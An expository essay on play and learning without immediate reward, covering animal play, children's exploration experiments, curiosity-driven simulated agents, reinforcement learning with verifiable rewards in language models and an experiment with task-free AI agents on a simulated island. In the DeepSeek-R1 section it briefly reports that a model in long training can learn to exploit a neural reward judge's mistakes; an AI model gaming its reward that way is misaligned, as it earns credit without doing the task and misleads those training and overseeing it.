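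The experiment showed that monkeys can learn a skill without any outside reward, and the researchers suggested that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things. But the sample was only eight monkeys, and a bare laboratory cage offers little else to do.

When Robert White published *Motivation Reconsidered* in 1959, most psychologists explained behaviour by needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. White argued that such needs could not explain why well-fed animals and children explore, handle things and play. He proposed a further motive, effectance, which makes having an effect on one's surroundings satisfying in itself and operates mostly when stronger needs are not pressing. According to White, animals and children gradually become competent by acting on this motive, without having to aim at competence.

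White's account separates the motive from its function, much as later researchers separated an agent's reward from the fitness score. He may not have explained anything, though. If the only evidence for a drive to manipulate things is that monkeys manipulate them, the drive is a new name for the behaviour. It becomes an explanation once it predicts which objects will interest an animal and when the interest will fade, as the bonuses for prediction error and learning progress are meant to do.

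### Could play be a learned means to food?

Behaviourists could reply to Harlow and White that secondary reinforcement explains the behaviour without a new drive. A monkey uses its hands to get food every day, so handling things might have become rewarding by association with food. If this explains play, ordinary rewards, some of them delayed, teach animals to play.

A learned reward should wear off when nothing follows it. Suppose a learner values opening a puzzle only because it expects food, and each opening without food removes a tenth of that value. After 50 such openings, about 0.5% of the value remains. Harlow's monkeys kept opening their puzzle, which counts against the theory that they had learned to value it through food, though not decisively. Animals persist longer when the original reward was irregular. Handling things also continued to bring the monkeys food at mealtimes, and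 they may not have distinguished the puzzle from other objects. But monkeys are good at telling objects apart, and a behaviourist defending the theory would have to assume that these ones failed to do so for 12 days.

The theory also predicts that play should develop only after it has been rewarded. Young rats need no training to play, according to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior suitable for studying the social brain*. All the rat strains studied share the same basic moves, which do not depend on the cortex. A behaviourist might reply that young rats associate their littermates with warmth, but this could explain only why they seek each other's company, and hardly why they attack each other's napes.

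Play in ground squirrels is even harder for the theory to explain. They play most in the first two weeks after leaving the burrow, but any benefit to a female in weaning a litter comes a year later. Because she plays before she has ever weaned a litter, her own experience can't have taught her that play helps her do it. More immediate benefits, such as better balance, could still strengthen the habit while she is young.

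If play is a learned way of getting food, hungry animals should play more. In an experiment by Sharpe and others, cited by Allison and colleagues, meerkat pups played more when they were given extra food. Japanese macaques handled stones more often in periods when people fed them several times a day. These results are the opposite of the prediction, but this may be partly because a hungry pup has to spend its time begging.

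The otters fit the theory better. Outdoors, they juggled about one and a half times as often when they were hungry, after adjusting for observation time. In zoos, a keeper often brings food after otters juggle, so the otters might have learned to associate juggling with food. The researchers suggest that juggling may be misdirected foraging. But a camera in one group's den showed no such increase with hunger. Adults juggled in 4.4% of the clips when hungry and 4.6% when full.

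Secondary reinforcement may explain some of what looks like play, including some juggling. But it is a poor general explanation of play, because so much play appears early in life, without training, and in animals that have enough to eat.

### Whether play is rewarding in itself

Rats will learn things in order to play. In *place conditioning*, an animal plays in one chamber and not in another, and researchers later test which it prefers. According to *Interacting Cannabinoid and Opioid Receptors in the Nucleus Accumbens Core Control Adolescent Social Play*, the chance to play works as a reward in such experiments. Animals will also perform a task or learn a maze to earn it. This shows that play is rewarding but not why, since a learned reward, such as money for people, can also teach new behaviour.

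The nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation and pleasure, is part of the system that responds to food and sex. *The role of social isolation in opioid addiction* reports that animals' brains release more opioids there during rough play, and that blocking opioid receptors there reduces play. Blocking dopamine, which has more to do with wanting something than with liking it, doesn't always reduce play. *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play* (2024) notes that morphine makes rats start playing more often and play for longer, without making them less anxious.

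*Endogenous opioids facilitate intrinsically-rewarded birdsong* reports that rats played less when researchers reduced the number of one type of opioid receptor in the medial preoptic area, a brain region that also helps make singing rewarding for some birds. This suggests that mammals and birds may share an old circuit that rewards social behaviour with no obvious external benefit.

None of this proves that a rat feels pleasure, and a drug that reduces play may also affect movement or interest in company. Most of the evidence comes from rats and from social play. For many other animals there are only indirect signs, such as their repeatedly returning to play. But together with the early appearance of play, the evidence makes a built-in reward much more likely than a learned association with food.

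If a rat's reward comes while it is wrestling, its brain can reinforce the behaviour within seconds. Animal play is therefore poor evidence that delayed reward can teach an animal, within its lifetime, to do things that bring no immediate benefit. It may still show that natural selection can produce such behaviour by favouring animals whose brains make play rewarding.

Researchers have only partly established that play helps animals survive or reproduce. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context in Wild, Immature Orangutans* (2024) still describes empirical support for theories of the evolution of play as scarce. To demonstrate selection directly, researchers would need to show that animals inherit differences in playfulness and that these differences affect how many offspring the animals leave. The studies of bears, horses and squirrels report only correlations between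 play and survival or offspring, and don't test whether playfulness is inherited.

Models at least show that selection could work this way. *Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Fair Play* describes a simulation in which young animals learn to cooperate through play. The habit of playing spread even when play killed many of them, because the survivors cooperated better as adults. *The practicality of practice* (2023) models when in youth an animal should play. If play improves foraging, which the animal needs to grow, the best time to play is early. If the benefit comes only at sexual maturity, playing early has no advantage over playing later, and very young animals should put food first. Very early play may therefore have evolved more for benefits that come within weeks, such as surer movement, than for success in adult life.

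## What studies of children's play show

Researchers have to infer from behavior what young rats and monkeys want, but a four-year-old can follow an instruction, choose between two toys and say which of two games is easier, so psychologists can change the task and see how her play changes. Psychologists also have to explain why human childhood lasts so long.

### A long time to explore

Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, but children in foraging societies can't support themselves until they are at least 15. Gopnik (2020) argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that this long childhood lets people explore first and use what they have learned later. Any learner with limited time should explore most at the start, when it knows least and has the most time left to use what it finds. A learner that settles too early may also miss a much better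 option that is unlike anything it has tried. Adults feed and protect children in the meantime, so children are free to explore, and they can do so without knowing that it prepares them for later.

If Gopnik is right, children should sometimes learn more than adults from the same task. She describes an experiment in which people chose whether to put blocks on a machine. Black striped blocks caused losses, and all the others brought rewards. After one loss, adults assumed that every black block would cause a loss, so they avoided them all and never found out that the black spotted ones brought rewards. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

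Emily Liquin and Gopnik reported a series of experiments with this kind of task in 2022. Children explored more than adults, even though they too expected to lose out by exploring. Adults who saw the sort of evidence that children had collected learned about as well as children, while children who saw the sort that adults had collected did about as badly as adults. The children's advantage therefore came from what they tried, not from better reasoning about the results.

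A child can earn less than an adult while learning more. Suppose there are 20 blocks, five each of black striped, black spotted, white striped and white spotted. Only the black striped blocks are bad, and each loses 2 points, while every other block earns 1. An adult who tries one black striped block, then avoids everything black and tries all the white blocks, finishes with 8 points. A child who tries every block finishes with 5. If another 20 blocks follow, the child can earn 15 by avoiding only the black striped ones, while the adult, still avoiding everything black, earns 10. The child is then ahead by 20 points to 18, but only because the task continued and she used what she had learned.

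There is some evidence that children explore more when they will have more chances to use what they learn. In *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* (2023), children often chose the more informative option even when it had given smaller rewards, and they did so slightly more in games with more choices left. However, they explored in the short games too. Children who reported a less predictable childhood explored less, perhaps because they had learned that information soon goes out of date, which gives them less reason to seek it.

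Exploration doesn't simply decline with age. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* (2023) cites several studies in which children and adolescents explored more than adults, but calls the cause of the later decline unclear. In *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025), older children switched more often between the things they could do with a new toy and were less likely to get stuck on one. They also stopped playing sooner. Younger children may be more willing to keep playing without trying a wider variety of things.

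### Toys that leave a question open

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget believed that young children learn about causes by exploring their surroundings. But later studies found that even older children are poor at designing experiments, because they tend to change several things at once. In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) tested whether children nevertheless prefer to play where there is something to find out.

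Researchers showed 64 preschoolers a box with two levers that could make a duck and a straw puppet pop up. In one group, the child and the experimenter always pressed the levers at the same time, so the child couldn't tell which lever did what. In three other groups, the child also saw each lever work separately. The experimenter then left each child with this box and a new one for 60 seconds.

Children who had seen only the ambiguous evidence spent longer with the old box. In two of the other groups children spent longer with the new box, and in the third they divided their time about equally. A liking for new things can't explain why the first group spent longer with the old box. Of the 16 children in that group, 12 pressed each lever separately at some point, which was enough to work out what each lever did.

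The children may not have been testing the levers on purpose, though. A child who plays with a puzzling toy for long enough will probably press each lever separately by chance. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, raised this objection and looked for a more specific test.

In the first experiment, 60 preschoolers watched an experimenter put four beads on a machine, one at a time. For some children every bead made the machine play music, and for the rest only two did. The experimenter then showed them that two new pairs of beads, one separable and one glued together, both worked. Only 1 of the 20 children who had seen all four earlier beads work pulled the separable pair apart and tried each bead separately, compared with 19 of the 40 who had seen only two work.

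Cook and colleagues compare this with choosing the action that should reduce uncertainty most. Suppose half of all beads work. If a pair works, it is equally likely that only the first bead works, only the second does, or both do. Testing one bead alone provides about 0.92 bits of information on average, close to the 1 bit from a fair coin toss. If 95% of beads work, the same test provides only about 0.28 bits. Putting the whole pair back on the machine gives the child no new information in either case.

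In a second experiment, 40 children were given only the glued pair of beads. Nine of the 20 who had seen some beads fail turned the pair on its end, so that one bead touched the machine at a time. Only one of the other 20 did. The researchers had not thought of this solution until some children in a pilot study tried it. Children in the two groups did about the same number of different things overall, so uncertainty hadn't simply made their play more varied.

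Later work supports the idea that children look for useful information. *What's in the Box?* (2023) reports that preschoolers consider whether exploring will improve their knowledge. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024) reports that four-year-olds prefer new activities and those from which they can learn the most.

These experiments make it plausible that finding something out is an immediate reward for a child. The child with the levers gets her answer as soon as the duck appears, so she doesn't have to wait until adulthood for a reward. But the experiments don't show that she was born with this motive, because by the age of four she has spent years in a world where knowing how things work helps her get what she wants.

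### Harder than it needs to be

Children often make things harder than they need to be, even though a child looking for information should look efficiently. They go down the slide backwards or try to cross a room without touching the floor. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether children accept such unnecessary difficulty specifically when they play.

In one study, 38 four- and five-year-olds did two simple tasks. In the pencil task, a child could take a pencil from a cup or reach up for one stuck to the wall. In the sticker task, the child could walk straight to a box of stickers or follow a winding path marked on the carpet. Each child did one task to help the experimenter and the other as a game.

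Of the 38 children, 31 took the easy route when they were helping, but 25 took a harder one when they were playing. The difference was clearest with the stickers, where no child took a detour when helping but 12 of 19 did when playing. The difference with the pencils was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

In doing these pointless things, the children gave themselves a new goal and pursued it efficiently. All 13 who played by taking a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took the longer way to the stickers kept to the path.

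In another experiment, children had to find a ball in a room with one drawer on one side and 12 on the other. The ball was equally likely to be on either side. A child who starts with the single drawer opens about four drawers on average, compared with almost ten for a child who starts with the 12. A second version used toys with two and eight buttons.

| Group | Chose the larger search to get something done | Chose the larger search in play |
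|---|---|---|
| Four- and five-year-olds, first study | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Four- and five-year-olds, replication | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Three-year-olds | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

Most of the older children who chose the larger search in play could say that the smaller one was easier, so they hadn't misunderstood. Only 12 of the 29 three-year-olds could identify the easier search. They may not have seen the difference, or they may have treated both tasks as play.

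The two conditions differed in more than the word "play". In the useful task, children had to guess where the ball was, while in the game they chose where they wanted to play hide-and-seek, which is a poor game with only one drawer. The path to the stickers is better evidence, because the child's target was the same in both conditions.

Chu and Schulz argue that play may reward thinking, not just learning. A child who invents a problem has to plan how to solve it, and may come up with ideas that no practical task would have led her to. If she explored only where she expected to learn something, she would miss discoveries she had no reason to expect. This benefit differs from that of testing levers and beads efficiently. Gopnik's theory allows for both, since she also counts searching through unlikely ideas as exploration.

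Chu and Schulz call their proposal speculative. They measured whether children took the harder route, but didn't test whether the children who took it had more ideas afterwards. Taking a harder route can also train movement, as biologists suggest happens when animals put themselves off balance, but walking along a line on a carpet probably gives a five-year-old little training.

In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that children at play hold themselves to the rules of an imaginary situation even when they would like to do something else, and that play therefore lets them act beyond their usual abilities.

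Inventing goals reduces the problem of delayed reward. A child who decides to walk the whole spiral or build a tower of six blocks succeeds or fails within a minute, soon enough for her to learn from the result. This doesn't explain why she wanted a goal in the first place.

### Steps without a destination

Learning to walk takes a lot of practice. In 2012 Karen Adolph and colleagues reported that infants aged 12 to 19 months took an average of 2,368 steps and fell 17 times per hour of free play. At that rate, six hours of activity would include about 14,000 steps and 100 falls.

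Whitney Cole, Scott Robinson and Adolph found in 2016 that half of 13-month-olds' bouts of walking lasted three steps or fewer, and that most bouts ended in the middle of the floor, not at a person or a toy. This suggests that infants often walk without being rewarded by reaching a destination.

In 2019, Justine Hoch, Sinclaire O'Grady and Adolph directly tested whether toys make infants walk more. They put some 15-month-olds in a room full of toys and others in a room with none. A caregiver sat in each room but did not interact with the child. Infants walked just as much without toys, although those with toys went farther from the caregiver and visited more of the room.

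This makes it unlikely that infants practise walking mainly to reach things, but their steps may still be rewarding. Each step changes what an infant sees and feels, and keeping her balance may be satisfying in itself. She may also value moving because it has often taken her to food, people and toys.

In 2018 Ori Ossmy and colleagues trained simulated football robots on the paths that infants had walked during free play. Over 1,000 matches against each rival, these robots consistently beat teams trained on straight lines, circles or squares. The infants' starts, stops and turns seem to have prepared the robots better than more regular paths did. The result shows that a learner can benefit from varied movement that was never aimed at the later task, though a robot team is only an indirect test of what helps a child.

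### Does pretending help later?

Many of the claimed benefits of pretend play would take years to appear, whereas walking improves within weeks. In 2013 Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed the evidence and compared three possibilities. Pretending might be essential to development, it might be one of several things that can help a child develop in the same way, or it might merely accompany other causes, such as attentive parents.

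"The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development", a 2013 review, found no good evidence that pretend play helps children solve problems. Pretend play seemed to be at most one of several ways to improve reasoning. The studies of language and emotional control were too weak to show whether pretend play is essential to their development, one of several things that help, or a by-product of something else. Results for creativity and intelligence were inconsistent, and some effects disappeared when experimenters did not know which children had played. In 1987, for example, Peter Smith and Susan Whitney repeated a test in which children had thought of more uses for objects after playing with them. The advantage disappeared when the experimenter didn't know who had played.

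Deena Weisberg, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff agreed that the field needed better studies but thought the existing ones, taken together, were more favourable to play. Caren Walker and Gopnik proposed that pretending exercises the ability to reason about what would happen if things were different. Their proposal gives researchers a more precise effect to look for, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence of later gains.

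Some later trials had positive results. In 2016, Rachel Thibodeau and colleagues randomly assigned 110 children between the ages of three and five to fantastical pretend play, non-imaginative play or their usual activities. After five weeks, only the first group had improved in *executive function*, which includes working memory and self-control. In a 2018 trial with 97 four-year-olds, Thalia Goldstein and Matthew Lerner compared dramatic games with block building and story time. They measured several social and emotional skills, and the dramatic games improved only emotional self-control.

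Adults organised and led the play in both trials. This is a good way to test whether pretending can teach something, but it provides less evidence about the play children start themselves. In 2022, Kayleigh Skene and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of play guided by an adult and found it somewhat better than direct instruction for early mathematics, though the guidance may explain this as much as the play does.

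Lillard has since studied Montessori schools, where children choose their own activities from prepared materials and spend little time pretending. In a 2025 trial, she and her colleagues followed 588 children who had entered lotteries for places at 24 public schools. At the end of kindergarten, those who won a place did better in reading, memory and executive function. The trial compared whole schools, so it can't isolate the effect of free choice, but it suggests that children can make such gains without much pretend play.

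The evidence that pretending has large, lasting benefits is therefore weak. But like the experiments with kittens, most trials compare more play with less, so they can't show what would happen to a child who never pretended.

### Virtual infants

If curiosity explains infants' play, a simulated infant whose only reward is curiosity should play too. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple agent in a room with one or two objects. The agent could move, look and push any object that was near and in view. One network learned to infer the agent's action from what the agent saw before and after it. A second network predicted how large the first network's error would be, and the agent favoured actions with a high predicted error.

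The agent first learned how its own movements changed its view. Once that became easy, it turned to the objects. It eventually spent 59% of its time where it could act on one, compared with 0.4% for an agent that moved at random. With two objects in the room, it brought them together and played with both. A version that looked 20 steps ahead instead of 40 learned to play with only one object.

Nobody had programmed these stages, and their order resembles an infant's. But nothing else in the room could move, so an agent looking for difficult predictions had little to turn to except the objects. Haber and colleagues describe their work as a proof of principle, not a full model of a child's mind.

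Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) added a caregiver in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*. The virtual infant has two arms and shares a room with two balls and the caregiver, who waits for it to point. If it points at her, she starts a game of hide-and-seek. If it points at a ball, she rolls that ball to the infant or throws it around the room. The researchers tried several curiosity rewards and counted how often the infant started a game.

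| What the infant was rewarded for | Episodes in which it started a game |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 39% |
| Prediction error | 73% |
| Disagreement among several models | 87% |
| Novelty (RND) | 91% |
| Learning progress, two versions | 42% and 14% |

Social play can therefore arise without a reward for being sociable. But rewards for novelty and for disagreement led to almost the same amount of it, so we can't tell from watching an infant start a game which of these rewards she has, if either. Rewards for learning progress worked badly, and one version led to fewer games than random movement did, although four-year-olds seem to follow their learning progress. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and another way of measuring progress might work better.

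The details of play can help distinguish the motives. The infant rewarded for prediction error spent much of its time hitting a ball back and forth between its own arms, because it never learned to predict the ball well. A child would probably get bored. Even if the infant's play matched a child's perfectly, other explanations would remain possible, because neither study tested whether an infant trained on a late reward would play the same way. Doyle and colleagues say that the parts of their agent are only high-level analogies to human abilities.

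### Praise, company and things to play with

In the same study, the caregiver made curiosity more rewarding. Most of the room stays still until she does something, so a responsive caregiver gives the infant a steady supply of events to predict. Doyle and colleagues varied how often she responded, from 1% of episodes to 99%. Infants with responsive caregivers became better at predicting difficult scenes with moving balls and people, even though the caregivers never praised them or gave them anything they needed.

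Real parents also applaud a child's first steps and admire her towers, so some of what looks like unrewarded practice may bring attention within seconds. Much of human play starts with imitation. Gopnik notes that children are more likely to copy unnecessary actions when the person who demonstrated them is present, which suggests they care about more than how the object works. Even a parent's silent presence can matter. Young rats are especially willing to approach a cue that predicts a shock when their mother is there, and a later experiment found a similar effect in preschoolers.

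Teaching can also narrow children's play. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) found that when an adult deliberately taught preschoolers one function of a toy, they did little else with it. Children explored more broadly when the adult seemed to discover the function by accident or broke off the lesson.

A promised reward can make play less attractive. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied preschoolers who liked drawing and promised some of them a certificate for doing it. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had been promised nothing. This result would be hard to explain if children drew only for what adults gave them, though praise may work differently from a certificate.

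Praise also poorly explains what children did in several experiments. The 15-month-olds walked around an empty room while their caregivers ignored them. The children with the levers, the beads and the spiral path played while the adults were out of sight. Earlier praise might have taught the children a habit that they kept up, but it could hardly have taught them to turn a glued pair of beads on its end.

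Toys supply their own rewards. A duck pops up when a child presses the right lever, and a badly placed block makes a tower fall. A child who stacks blocks for an hour gets hundreds of such results, each within a second or so of her action, so she can see whether she did what she set out to do. If she cares about that, she can learn to stack blocks without help from a reward that is years away.

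## Language models: training on final answers, and activity without a task

A language model that writes several thousand words of mathematics may get only a single reward at the end, based on whether the final answer is right. Since 2025, researchers have trained many *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, with rewards of this kind. They call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It tests what a delayed reward can teach a model already trained on a large amount of text.

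### One number for the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known case. The developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. For mathematics, a simple program checked the final answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags, but not for the reasoning's content. The developers did not use a neural network to judge answers because they found that a model in long training can learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

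DeepSeek used the group comparison described earlier, which turns each reward rᵢ into a score:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every word of a right answer more likely, including any pointless detours, and every word of a wrong answer less likely. Only the average over many questions separates useful habits from useless ones. If answers in which the model checks its work are right 30% of the time and other answers 20%, checking will become more common, even though it isn't itself rewarded.

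DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 problems from AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. In the January 2025 preprint, the model's score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The later version in *Nature* gives a final score of 77.9%. It also reports that scores and answer lengths jumped after about 8,200 training steps, when the developers raised the limit on length, which may explain the difference between the two final scores. The model scored 86.7% when it answered each problem many times and only its most common answer counted.

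During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. In the middle of an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and began to re-examine its work. A check like this earns nothing when the model makes it, and the reward may come thousands of tokens later, so a late reward can make unrewarded steps more common. But the check, like the intermediate points in Ran-Milo and colleagues' network, helps the model with the answer it is working on and is not practice for a different problem.

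The model also mixed languages and wrote reasoning that people found hard to read, since the reward didn't depend on consistent language or readability. The developers started training the public model, DeepSeek-R1, with thousands of readable examples.

### Creating ability or selecting it

The base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. On a problem with that success rate, a group of 16 attempts includes at least one right answer about 93% of the time, so training has correct attempts to reinforce from the start. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training does more than select among answers the model can already produce.

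The measure *pass@k* counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. With one attempt, models trained by reward did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark tested. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

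Suppose, for example, that the base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to some of the hardest problems. In a set of school-level problems, the base model solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23. The researchers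 found the same crossing pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base models' range, but that models that learned from a stronger model's solutions could solve problems their own base models could not. Similarly, DeepSeek found that a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba did better when it imitated DeepSeek-R1 than when DeepSeek trained it directly by reward.

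This is strong evidence about the models tested, but whether an answer is "already within the base model's range" is a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible sequence of words some probability, however small, so strictly speaking, reward can only select from what the model could already produce. The same is true of AlphaZero, since its untrained network could have played a brilliant game by luck. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. The practical question is whether right answers are common enough for training to find them.

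### One success in a thousand

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries. The chance that a group of 64 attempts includes a success is

1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6%

The other 94% of the time, every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of any success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
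| 1 in 10 | 99.9% |

When one attempt in 64 succeeds, it gets an A of about 7.9 and each failure gets −0.13, so a rare success has a large effect. As the success rate rises, more groups become informative and learning speeds up. For a model that starts with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about one group in 16 is informative, which may be enough, but at 1 in a million only about one group in 15,600 is.

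Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to teach models to solve problems that they could not learn to solve from reward alone. With ordinary training, the share of problems that five models could solve in 256 attempts fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The researchers then looked for problems just inside and just outside each model's range. In each of three rounds, they had the model imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems before training it by reward. This raised the share to 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models. The small number of teacher solutions provided the first successes that reward could not.

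Easier problems can also provide those successes, as the short chains did for Ran-Milo and colleagues' network. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that rewarding a model for sub-tasks it can already solve leads it to produce long solutions that the base model did not.

Whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on how we define "ability". The model can now routinely find a solution that it used to find once in a thousand attempts, but none of the individual steps are new.

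### Building new skills from old ones

Two kinds of experiment challenge Yue and colleagues' conclusion. In the first, researchers train models for longer. The main example is ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, whose developers claim that a model can discover solutions outside its base model's range, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time.

In the second kind, researchers control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models some individual functions that transform strings of characters, but held back their combinations. For example, f might reverse a string and g might double its last letter, so that g turns "cat" into "catt" and f turns that into "ttac". According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), training by reward helped the models learn combinations they had not seen, and they could use what they had learned in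 new settings.

Other groups have had less success. The models in *OMEGA* (2025) became good at separate mathematical skills, often solving more than 69% of the problems that needed only one, but usually failed problems that needed two together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), researchers rewarded some models for single insertions or deletions and others for long tasks that mixed the two. Training on single edits helped little or not at all with the long tasks, while training on long tasks improved performance on both. Practising the parts of a skill evidently doesn't always teach a model to switch between them.

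*Select and Improve* (2026) reports an even clearer contrast among models rewarded for solving chains of three to five small algebra problems. Models that had first seen worked examples of two-part chains improved a lot. Models without those examples did not improve at all, though they had the separate skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that models without the examples almost never completed a chain, so they had few successes to learn from.

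In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reward taught models to combine skills once they had learned each one well enough.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reward extended what a model could do in 128 attempts only when the base model's training text had covered the task thinly, leaving room to improve, and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which base models' training text covers extensively, while the more optimistic results come mostly from artificial tasks.

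That explanation fits most of the evidence, but ordinary training can also make problems solvable that a model could not solve at first. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Training made a fair number of them solvable, but as it continued, the model lost the ability to solve more and more problems that it could solve before. When the researchers restricted updates to the hardest group, which the model had solved in none of eight attempts, the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts rose above the base model's. Further training on easier problems tended to lower that number. What a model learns from one problem can help it solve another, so a problem it learns nothing from at first may become useful later in training.

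Training with reward has been much less successful at producing new methods. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that learned to write programs simulating moving objects. Their share of fully correct programs rose from almost zero to 60–70% on combinations they had not trained on, such as a moving box with gravity, but stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* reports the same for new strategies in mathematics.

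Training may also raise a model's scores without changing it much internally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward changed which answers a model gave but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Similarly, *Primitives and Paths* summarises experiments by Qin and colleagues in which models became more reliable at carrying out solutions they had already learned, but weak planning still limited them on unfamiliar problems.

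The self-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero also probably came from its base model. Yue and colleagues found long solutions with similar reflection among 2,048 attempts by a base model on the hardest AIME problems. Base models learn from text in which people write "wait" and correct themselves. Delayed reward then made self-checking much more common, which is a substantial achievement but easier than inventing it.

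It is less certain that such training builds general ability. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions than with problems whose answers a program can check. On some scheduling and routing-type problems, models improved by learning superficial shortcuts.

### An island without a task

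In all these experiments, people choose the problems and check the answers. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT did neither. They connected a coding assistant to a body on a small simulated island and gave it no task. In the main experiment, they ran 13 separate copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours each.

The island has platforms of different heights, 12 cubes, a rock, a ring and a highest point called the Spire. An agent reads a text description of every object's position and can move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation. It kept only its files, including one for events and one for knowledge and techniques. The agent received no reward, and its weights never changed. Like the meta-trained language agents described earlier, it could save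 lessons in writing for later use, but nobody had trained it to do so on this island.

The agents stacked cubes, climbed platforms, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled with the rock. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire. One agent spent almost the whole time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and chose a different subject each hour. Another recorded 50 cycles of juggling two blocks, then realised that they had taken only 2.4 seconds, although a single block needs about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. It had been catching the blocks just after letting go of them. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

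Some of this closely resembles the way Chu and Schulz saw children invent unnecessary difficulties. The agents also returned to earlier activities and varied them, as Burghardt's definition of play requires. His other criteria are harder to apply, since nobody knows whether a language model can find an activity rewarding or be relaxed.

### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent a goal and an hour in a fresh copy of the island, and compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 newcomers whose memory files were empty.

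| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, which almost all the experienced agents had discovered. If the 30 hours had made no difference, a gap as large as eight to two would appear about 4% of the time. Building one tall tower takes less special knowledge, and an agent can probably learn enough during the test.

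To find out whether the notes caused the improvement, the researchers erased every mention of one technique from an agent's files and ran five tests with and without it. Without its notes on the rock, one agent built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals did not change significantly. Another agent had learned to throw a block while jumping, which sends the block much higher. After the researchers erased its notes on this, the agent needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire.

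Six agents had discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers had not known was possible. A coding model had added the rule that allowed it when writing the simulation. So activity without a task led to useful knowledge that nobody had planned for the agents to find. But the erasing tests cover only three agents, which the researchers selected, and repeating a test five times doesn't correct for the small, selected sample.

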